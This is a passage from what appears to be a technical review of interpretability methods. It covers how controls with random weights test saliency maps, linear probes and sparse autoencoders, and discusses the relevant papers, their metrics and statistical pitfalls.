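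The same paper examines how these coordinates stay large. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights that write to a coordinate, and the raw gradients opposing it were about a hundred times too weak to balance it. But Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which makes the effect of a small but persistent gradient much larger. After this scaling, the gradients were strong enough to keep the large coordinates large. However, they were about equally strong for coordinates that later collapsed, so they don't explain which coordinates stay large.

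It is also unclear whether the outliers do anything useful. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models performed no worse without them. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for their predictions, where a large first-token outlier reappeared. The paper takes this as a sign that the outlier has a function. Both findings could be right if a model benefits from a very long vector on the first token, and the optimiser and normalisation gains determine whether that length is concentrated in one coordinate or spread over hundreds.

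## Saliency maps from networks with randomised weights

Random weights can also test methods of explaining a network's answers. The earlier cases examined measurements of the network itself, such as the length of a vector or the share of attention on one token. A saliency map is a picture computed from an image classifier and meant to show which parts of an image mattered for its answer. If the same calculation on a network with random weights gives the same picture, the picture is poor evidence about what the trained network learned.

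### How the methods compute a map

Let $S(x)$ be the score that an image classifier gives one class for the image $x$. The simplest saliency map is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and most other methods alter the calculation to get a clearer picture. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

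Some methods multiply by the image itself. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline $b$, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - b) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\, dt.$$

Here $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the score, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of this map add up to $S(x) - S(b)$, so the method divides the difference in score among the pixels. A pixel that is black in both images always gets zero.

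Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through ReLU units. An ordinary gradient passes through a unit only if the unit was active on the input image. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive, and sets it to zero otherwise. The resulting maps look much cleaner, but they are no longer gradients of the score.

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, adds the maps together, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. This gives a coarse map, so a variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

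### The tests of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these methods on several networks. One was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. Its top five predictions included the correct class 93.9% of the time. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

In cascading randomisation, they re-initialised the layers one after another, from the output layer down, and recomputed the map after each step until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps in Inception v3. In independent randomisation, they re-initialised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

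They also retrained networks on data whose labels they had shuffled. These networks memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Unlike a random network, such a network has been fully trained, but on data with no real relationship between images and labels. The test therefore isolates the effect of learning that relationship. However, each test requires training a new network.

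Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one by signed value and the other by absolute value. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with Gaussian noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

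| Method | Cascading randomisation | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changed | changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changed | changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | signs changed almost at once, outline stayed visible | signs changed, outline stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

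Guided Grad-CAM also showed no change under cascading randomisation. Re-initialising single layers gave similar results. The starkest example was a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the same architecture with completely random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests and the two guided methods fail. But whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. By SSIM, its ImageNet maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' maps did.

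### Why a map can survive random weights

Multiplying by the input is the simplest way for a saliency map to keep the image's outline. If a network computes $w \cdot x$, its gradient map is just $w$, which is white noise when the weights are random. Gradient × input gives $w \odot x$, which is still a noisy copy of the image with random weights.

Guided backpropagation never multiplies by the image, but it partly reconstructs it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues that found this even for random Gaussian weights. A network with one hidden layer shows how it can happen. Let

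$$S(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(0,\, w_k \cdot x),$$

where the entries of every $w_k$ are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient is the sum of $v_k w_k$ over the active units. A unit is active only if $w_k \cdot x$ is positive, so the weight vectors of active units lean towards the image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w_k \mid w_k \cdot x > 0\,] = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

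In the ordinary gradient, $v_k$ is negative as often as positive, so the weight vectors' components along $x$ cancel on average. Guided backpropagation drops the units with negative $v_k$, so the components add up. In a convolutional layer, $x$ is a small patch of the image, such as 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. If 250 units remain, all with the same $v_k$, the sum of their weight vectors has a cosine of about 0.93 with the patch, even though the network is untrained.

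Even the plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across a picture, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an evenly lit area, these units are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. At an edge, some are active and others aren't, so the edge stands out in the gradient for almost any filter.

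In all three examples, structure in the input passes through the calculation, just as the statistics of real text can pass through an untrained transformer. Edge-detection software, which uses no trained model, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

### Signs, black pixels and noise

Earlier in 2018, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had made the broader claim that random and trained networks produced similar maps under several methods, including integrated gradients. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to the way the maps had been compared.

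Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and integrated gradients gives all of them zero whatever the weights. Suppose two maps of absolute values share a fraction $q$ of zeros and are otherwise unrelated. Their expected rank correlation is then about

$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2},$$

because both maps rank every zero below every other pixel. With half the pixels black, this gives 0.86, and with 80% black it gives 0.98. A correlation near 1 could therefore arise without any agreement about which parts of the digit mattered.

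When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. To interpret this value, they multiplied the images by random vectors and compared the results in the same way. The average correlation was 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from multiplying by the input. When they used signed values, the correlation fell to zero.

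This objection succeeds for integrated gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports both signed and unsigned correlations, and describes the method as a case where visual inspection and the ranking disagree. The practical warning still holds, since many people look at the picture without computing the signed correlation. Sundararajan and Taly suggest showing positive and negative values separately, though they agree that researchers need to study how people read such pictures. Their reply doesn't cover guided backpropagation.

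Noise causes the opposite error. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, which for two patches $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have zero covariance and so an SSIM close to zero, which counts as a perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the gradient may pass partly because its maps are noisy.

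Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much noise affects these scores. They averaged each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing. Gradient-based methods then scored much worse, while guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. Noise therefore improves the scores of gradient-based methods, but the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of that gap.

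### Tasks with a single object

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too. The workshop paper cites a result in which a simple classifier reached about 2% error on MNIST using only the features of an untrained convolutional network. Maps from the trained and random networks could therefore be similar because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, since the task determines both what the network learns and which images researchers test it on.

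They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from any map an untrained network would produce. In one, they deleted the bottom half from about half the digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and a second to identify the digit. A third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one determined the label.

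Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on all three tasks. For the espresso and baboon photographs, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both.

The evidence consists of example maps with no similarity scores, but a few clear differences are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. The examples also fit the reconstruction account. A unit contributes to the map only if a positive gradient reaches it, so trained weights can determine which region appears, while the fine detail within that region comes from the image.

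The result does less to show that guided backpropagation is useful for checking a network. In the X-ray example, a doctor shown the map would have seen the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything about bones. The method seems to help only when the image contains something that the trained network should ignore and a random one would not.

### Trained layers beneath random ones

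Binder and colleagues also object to the order of cascading randomisation. Partway through, the network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the random upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. A correct map should give that pixel zero before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar.

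They illustrated this by randomising everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, an older image classifier. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. After randomisation, the maps still showed the outline of a fish as important and the surface of a lake as unimportant.

Large activations in $\phi$ also tend to stay influential. A theorem in the paper covers two groups of positive activations, equal in number, that are combined using random weights of mean zero. Every activation in one group is at least 10 times as large as every activation in the other. If the contribution of the larger activations is positive, the chance that the smaller ones contribute more is at most about 3%.

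Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. Since the network's behaviour had changed little, a correct saliency map should also have changed little.

These are good reasons not to penalise a method for similarity in the middle of a cascade. They don't explain guided backpropagation's result at the end, where no trained layer remains. They also don't apply to the X-ray comparison, which used a completely random network.

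Binder and colleagues had another reason to doubt the randomisation test's rankings: a different test reversed them. They blurred the 30 regions that each map marked as most important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

But when Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 methods with occlusion tests in *Back to the Baseline*, the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the important pixels they removed. They proved that this happens even in a linear model. If the test replaces the pixels with black, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the best possible methods, but if it adds random noise to them, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are.

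*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) gives another reason for caution. On one removal-based measure for VGG-16, where lower is better, guided backpropagation scored 3.28, a random map 3.57 and integrated gradients 4.84, so integrated gradients did worse than random. Zimmermann and Loho had also chosen the best layer for guided backpropagation, an advantage that integrated gradients did not have. The conflict between the two kinds of test therefore shows that at least one ranks methods badly, but not that occlusion is the better test.

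### Repairs to the test

The averaging over 50 perturbed images is one of two repairs that Hedström and colleagues propose. The other, the efficient test, randomises the whole network at once and compares how disordered the maps are before and after. It sorts a map's pixel values into bins, lets $p_i$ be the share in bin $i$, and computes

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}.$$

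A random network should produce a less informative map than a trained one, so a positive score is good. Pure noise no longer gets the best score, because it is equally disordered for both networks and scores about zero.

The bins in this repair record how many pixels have each value but not where those pixels are, so shuffling the map's pixels would leave $\xi$ unchanged. Two maps could show exactly the same edges and still get a good score if the random network's values were more evenly spread. The efficient test therefore no longer measures whether the two maps look alike, which was the original concern.

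It also changes the rankings, placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. A map of random numbers didn't always come last. Hedström and colleagues then checked how consistently each test behaves under small and large disturbances to the images or the network. The efficient test was the most reliable in nine of the 16 comparisons, the averaging test in seven and the original test in none. All the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and some differences were not statistically significant.

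The maps from all the methods they tested changed at least somewhat after randomisation. Hedström and colleagues therefore say that all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights. Binder and colleagues think the similarity scores should be used only for such a yes-or-no test. If both are right, the test can rule out a method that ignores the weights entirely, but it can't show which of the common methods is better. A stricter version could use many random networks and test the difference for significance, as some studies of probes do.

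### What a pass shows

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition for an explanation method. The test is not sufficient, as shown by an artificial method that seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and displays the output as the saliency map. Any change in the weights produces a completely different map, so the method scores nearly perfectly on the test's similarity measure, even though its maps contain no information about which pixels mattered.

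Methods that respond to the weights can also contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method defines importance through its own assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and randomising the weights can't show which assumptions suit a given question.

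Recent papers differ in what they conclude when a method passes the randomisation test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time, and concludes only that its maps depend on the learned parameters. *P-TAME* (2025) likewise presents the test as a check of sensitivity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further and takes low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot establish this.

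The criticisms have changed some practices. *Playing the network backward* (2026) re-initialises every layer of a network before comparing maps on 565 images, and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' argument. It still takes absolute values before computing rank correlations, because the maps of the original and randomised networks may follow different sign conventions. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient test to satellite and aerial images.

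*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) uses the original test and both repairs to measure what it calls correctness. For the explanation method CRAFT, the maps from before and after randomisation became more similar as two of the three networks became more accurate, which the paper describes as worsening correctness. A narrower reading is that randomisation changed the maps of better-trained networks less. The paper also treats lower scores as better on all three tests, although Hedström and colleagues designed the efficient test so that higher is better. Grad-CAM scored close to zero on all three. On the original test, that means the map changed completely, but on the efficient test it means that randomisation made the map no more disordered. The paper concludes that these measures are not suited to Grad-CAM.

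## Probes trained on randomly initialised language models

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. To test a language model for grammar, for example, they run sentences through it, record the vector $h$ at each word, and train the probe to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. A linear probe computes

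$$P(\text{part of speech}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged.

Probes can score above 90% even on models with random weights. So if the probe labels 97% of the words in new sentences correctly, that accuracy alone doesn't show that the model has computed their parts of speech.

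### Why probes do well on random layers

An untrained embedding matrix gives each word its own random vector. Suppose the rows of $E$ are the vectors of $n$ words. To give these words the scores in a list $y$, a linear probe needs a direction $w$ with $Ew = y$. If the vectors have at least $n$ entries, random rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so a solution exists for any $y$. A probe on vectors with 1,000 entries can therefore learn an arbitrary label for each of 1,000 words. It can't do this for a whole vocabulary, but the 1,000 most common words make up most of an ordinary text.

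A word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. Assigning each word its most frequent tag was correct 89.9% of the time, and a probe on untrained embeddings did about equally well.

Zhang and Bowman also tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state. One untrained LSTM layer raised the accuracy to 93.8%, against 97.0% for the best trained model. The gain seems to come from neighbouring words, which can show, for example, whether "race" is a verb, as in "they race", or a noun, as in "a race". A random layer mixes the neighbours into each word's vector, and the probe can memorise the combinations. When they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, untrained LSTMs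 did better than all the trained ones.

Memorising takes many examples, though. When the probe was trained on only 1% of its training sentences, its accuracy on the untrained layer fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% achieved by picking each word's most frequent tag. Accuracy on the best trained model was still 94.8%.

Earlier work on translation models had found that the first layer did better than the second on parts of speech. The untrained LSTM had the same order, with 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second, so the difference may come from the architecture rather than from grammar stored in the first layer during training.

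Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on ten tasks about whole sentences in *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018). Their untrained networks had random layers on top of trained word embeddings. The table gives accuracies for one LSTM design and for a baseline that averages the word embeddings.

| Task | Average of embeddings | Random layers | Layers trained on English–French translation |
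|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural object | 79.8% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs. An average of the words was therefore nearly enough to predict the main verb's tense, even though the task seems to require working out the structure of the sentence.

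The last row is harder to explain, because the random layers did far better than the average. Conneau and colleagues suspected some bias in the architecture. Another untrained LSTM, which used only its final states, scored 51.1% on this task. A random baseline is therefore informative only if it has the same design as the trained network. *No Training Required* (2019), a later study of random sentence encoders, found that they did best on tasks that mostly require detecting certain words.

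### Random labels instead of random weights

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and randomised the labels. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

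On the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The MLP's slightly higher accuracy on real parts of speech may come from its greater ability to memorise.

Random weights show how well a probe does without the network's training, and random labels show how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang used both with a linear probe:

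| Source of the vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's trained word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained LSTM, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang conclude that word identity is harder to read from the second layer than from the untrained LSTM, so the probe must be using something the network learned.

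The untrained LSTM's selectivity of 20.6 shows that a layer can have high selectivity for a property without having learned it. High selectivity may still indicate that the representation encodes the property, which is how the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it.

Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.5% accuracy on a control task for a method that was the most selective in its other tests. It therefore questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The network supplies the word's identity, and the probe only has to attach a label to it.

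Researchers now adapt control tasks to the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

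### A significance test against random networks

These early studies compared a trained network with one or two random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

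The paper's counterpart to the salmon is a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's token vectors. A simple probe using these averages did better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive or negative.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the fish's signals were noise and would have disappeared with enough data, whereas a random BERT passes on information about which words a review contains, and a word like "terrible" is a clue to the review's verdict. Correcting for multiple tests removed the salmon's signals, but it would not remove this result. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for measuring what training added.

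The proposed test uses random networks as the baseline instead:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Draw $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each one, including training a new probe, and record the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the real one, and compute

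$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 80% on the trained network, and 2 of 20 random networks reach 80% or more. Then $p = 3/21 \approx 0.14$, and the result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. If none of them reaches 80%, $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. This is the smallest possible value for $B = 20$, and a single random network that reaches 80% would make the result non-significant.

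With $B = 100$, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$. If four random networks match the trained one, $p$ is $5/101 \approx 0.0495$, and a fifth match raises it above 0.05, to $6/101 \approx 0.059$.

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. If the trained network were another random network, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B + 1$ networks, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(B+1)$. This is the p-value it gets if it does come first. Without the added 1, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of random networks can justify.

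### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

In the revised paper, the researchers apply the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks.

The first is film-review sentiment in BERT, with 1,000 sentences and a linear probe on each layer. Every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random networks at a threshold of 0.05, meaning that for every layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The trained model's advantage tended to increase in later layers.

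The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, so this result doesn't show that training adds nothing about sentiment. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, and with ten-fold cross-validation each probe trains on only 900 sentences. A linear probe with nearly as many parameters as examples can easily overfit, which makes its scores noisy.

The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than their random counterparts. The effect sizes were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag.

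Earlier results suggested that the trained model would have a clearer advantage. Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set also had about 500 sentences, and their untrained LSTM scored about 20 points below the best trained model. The gap between trained and untrained embeddings was about 10 points. It isn't clear why BERT's outer layers did no better than random ones, but the two studies used different networks, texts and probes.

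Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported that linear probes can predict where a place is from a language model's activations on its name. For the third experiment, *Dead Salmons* repeated this with Pythia-160m, predicting latitude and longitude. It randomised the blocks but kept the trained embeddings. It measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location.

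Probes on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so much of the geographic information was available before the first block. Probes after the random blocks reached about 0.38. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, with an effect size of about 25, meaning the gap was about 25 times the spread among the random networks.

An effect size of 25 need not mean a large difference in $R^2$. All the random networks shared the same embeddings, so their scores may have been nearly identical. If the scores' standard deviation were 0.004, for example, a gap of 0.1 would give an effect size of 25.

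The researchers conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. But the comparison with random blocks can't establish this, because those blocks lose some of the embeddings' information. A model whose blocks passed the embeddings on unchanged would keep an $R^2$ of 0.45 and beat the random networks without computing anything about geography. To show that the trained blocks add spatial information, the final layers' $R^2$ also has to exceed 0.45.

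### Gain over random layers, not presence of information

The test measures how much better a probe does on trained layers than on random ones. The revised paper also interprets its results as improvements over the random baseline. A layer can fail the test and still contain the information. In an extreme case, Conneau and colleagues' word-content task, the probe identified the right word 58.3% of the time after translation training, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 0.5% of the time. The trained network clearly carried information about the words, but it would fail the test because the random layers scored 88.8%.

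BERT's vectors contain information about sentiment, since the probes beat guessing at every layer. That may be enough for someone who only wants to classify reviews. The comparison with a randomly initialised model is relevant to the further claim that training produced the information or made it easier to read.

Even when a probe does better on a trained network than on every random one, the trained network may not use the property the probe finds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showing that probes can find properties that a network encodes but doesn't use for its task. Showing that the network uses a property requires changing its activations and observing the effect on its output.

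### Can false findings remain?

The researchers write that if all the weights are re-initialised, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". Read literally, this conflicts with their guarantee for the same test, which is only that a network drawn from the null distribution gets $p \le \alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. With $B = 100$ and a threshold of 0.05, a random network passes if it ranks among the top five of 101, which happens about 5% of the time.

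Testing many layers raises the risk of a false positive. If the results for BERT's 12 layers were independent, a randomly initialised BERT would have a 46% chance of passing at one or more layers. Layers of the same network usually give similar results, so the true figure is probably lower, but still likely to be well above 5%.

The standard Bonferroni correction would require $p \le 0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$ for each layer. No layer can reach that threshold with 100 random networks; at least 239 would be needed. A simpler solution is to compare only the best layer's score from each network, trained or random. This gives one p-value for the whole network but doesn't show which layers are responsible.

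The claim is easier to defend if it covers only systematic artefacts. If a probe does well on random networks because word identity survives in them, it will do about equally well on all of them, so this advantage no longer counts as a finding. Even then, the claim doesn't cover the experiment on places, which kept the trained embeddings.

### The choice of null, and the cost

The paper also lists null models that need less compute, but some, such as a random rotation of the activations, are unsuitable for probes. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so it should get the same score on the rotated vectors as on the originals. Every null score then equals the real one, so $p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1$ however much the network has learned.

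Shuffling the labels is another control, but it only tests whether the probe does better than chance. A probe trained on a randomly initialised BERT can pass that test, because the model's vectors contain information about the words. Gaussian noise is a similarly weak baseline. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares BERT's vectors with noise of the same variance. The noise contains no information about the text, so beating it doesn't show that BERT does more than preserve word identity.

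Random controls can also be more selective. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses random networks that each keep one property of the trained weights. This can help show which property matters.

*Dead Salmons* answers the objection that such testing takes too much compute by pointing out that it requires no retraining of the network and that $B = 20$ random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This is fair for linear probes. The sentiment experiment needs 12,000 probes, because it uses 100 random networks, 12 layers and ten-fold cross-validation, but each probe is small and quick to train. Larger probes would need more compute, and 20 networks are too few to correct for testing multiple layers.

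Many studies still use only one random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for individual coordinates that pick out a concept in three language models and compares each model with one random version. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. The gaps are large, but with only one random network per model ($B = 1$), the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, so the comparison can't serve as a significance test.

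*Dead Salmons* also says that its framework is not meant for exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. This exemption is reasonable because an unexpectedly accurate probe can be a good reason to look closer. But someone who tries 50 properties on 12 layers and reports only the best result has chosen it from 600 results. They should test that property and layer again on new sentences, with random networks as the baseline, before presenting the result as a finding.

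## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's activations into thousands of parts, which a language model then describes in words. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require a researcher to choose a property to look for in advance. Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) applied this method to networks with random weights and to trained networks given noise as input. The descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones in many settings, but close to chance when the input was noise.

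### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model seems to represent more features than its residual stream has coordinates, which is possible if only a few features are active at any one token. Researchers call this superposition. An SAE is a small network that tries to separate the features again. It turns a residual stream vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

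$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The main experiments of Heap and colleagues used $k = 32$ and 64 latents for every entry of $h$. Pythia-6.9b's vectors have 4,096 entries, so its autoencoders have 262,144 latents.

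Using random weights as a control requires more compute here than in the earlier cases, because every layer of every random network needs its own SAE. The five conditions for Pythia-6.9b took about 350 hours on one GPU.

### Fuzzing and AUROC

Describing 262,144 latents by hand is impractical, so in automated interpretability researchers give a language model the passages on which a latent was most active, and it writes a short explanation, such as "The color 'black'". Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for this and sampled 100 latents from each SAE.

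The main test of the explanations was fuzzing, which marks some tokens in a passage, either ones that activated the latent or ones that did not. Llama then uses the explanation to classify the marks as correct or incorrect.

The score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1 and a guessing judge gets 0.5. If the judge only answers yes or no, accepting a share $t$ of the correct markings and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, then

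$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}.$$

A judge that accepts 90% of the correct markings and 20% of the incorrect ones therefore scores 0.85.

### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues compared five versions of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first two were the trained model and the step-0 model. Two more were matched re-randomisations, one of which kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. The fifth kept all the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with a freshly drawn Gaussian vector.

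The average scores appear only as curves. For Pythia-6.9b, the curves for the trained model and the three random ones overlap, while the curve for the noise condition is close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions was narrower in larger models.

The paper also prints the scores of 16 randomly sampled latents per condition in Pythia-6.9b, two from each of eight layers. Their averages are:

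| Version of Pythia-6.9b | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Trained, with noise embeddings | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each number comes from only eight latents, so small differences mean little. But there is no sign here that training raises the score, and in the later layers the random models scored higher than the trained one.

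The experiment covers three of the four combinations of weights and inputs, leaving out a random network fed with fresh noise. That combination would almost certainly also score at chance. If so, the results would fit the pattern expected when structure in the input passes through the network.

### Why fresh noise removes the result

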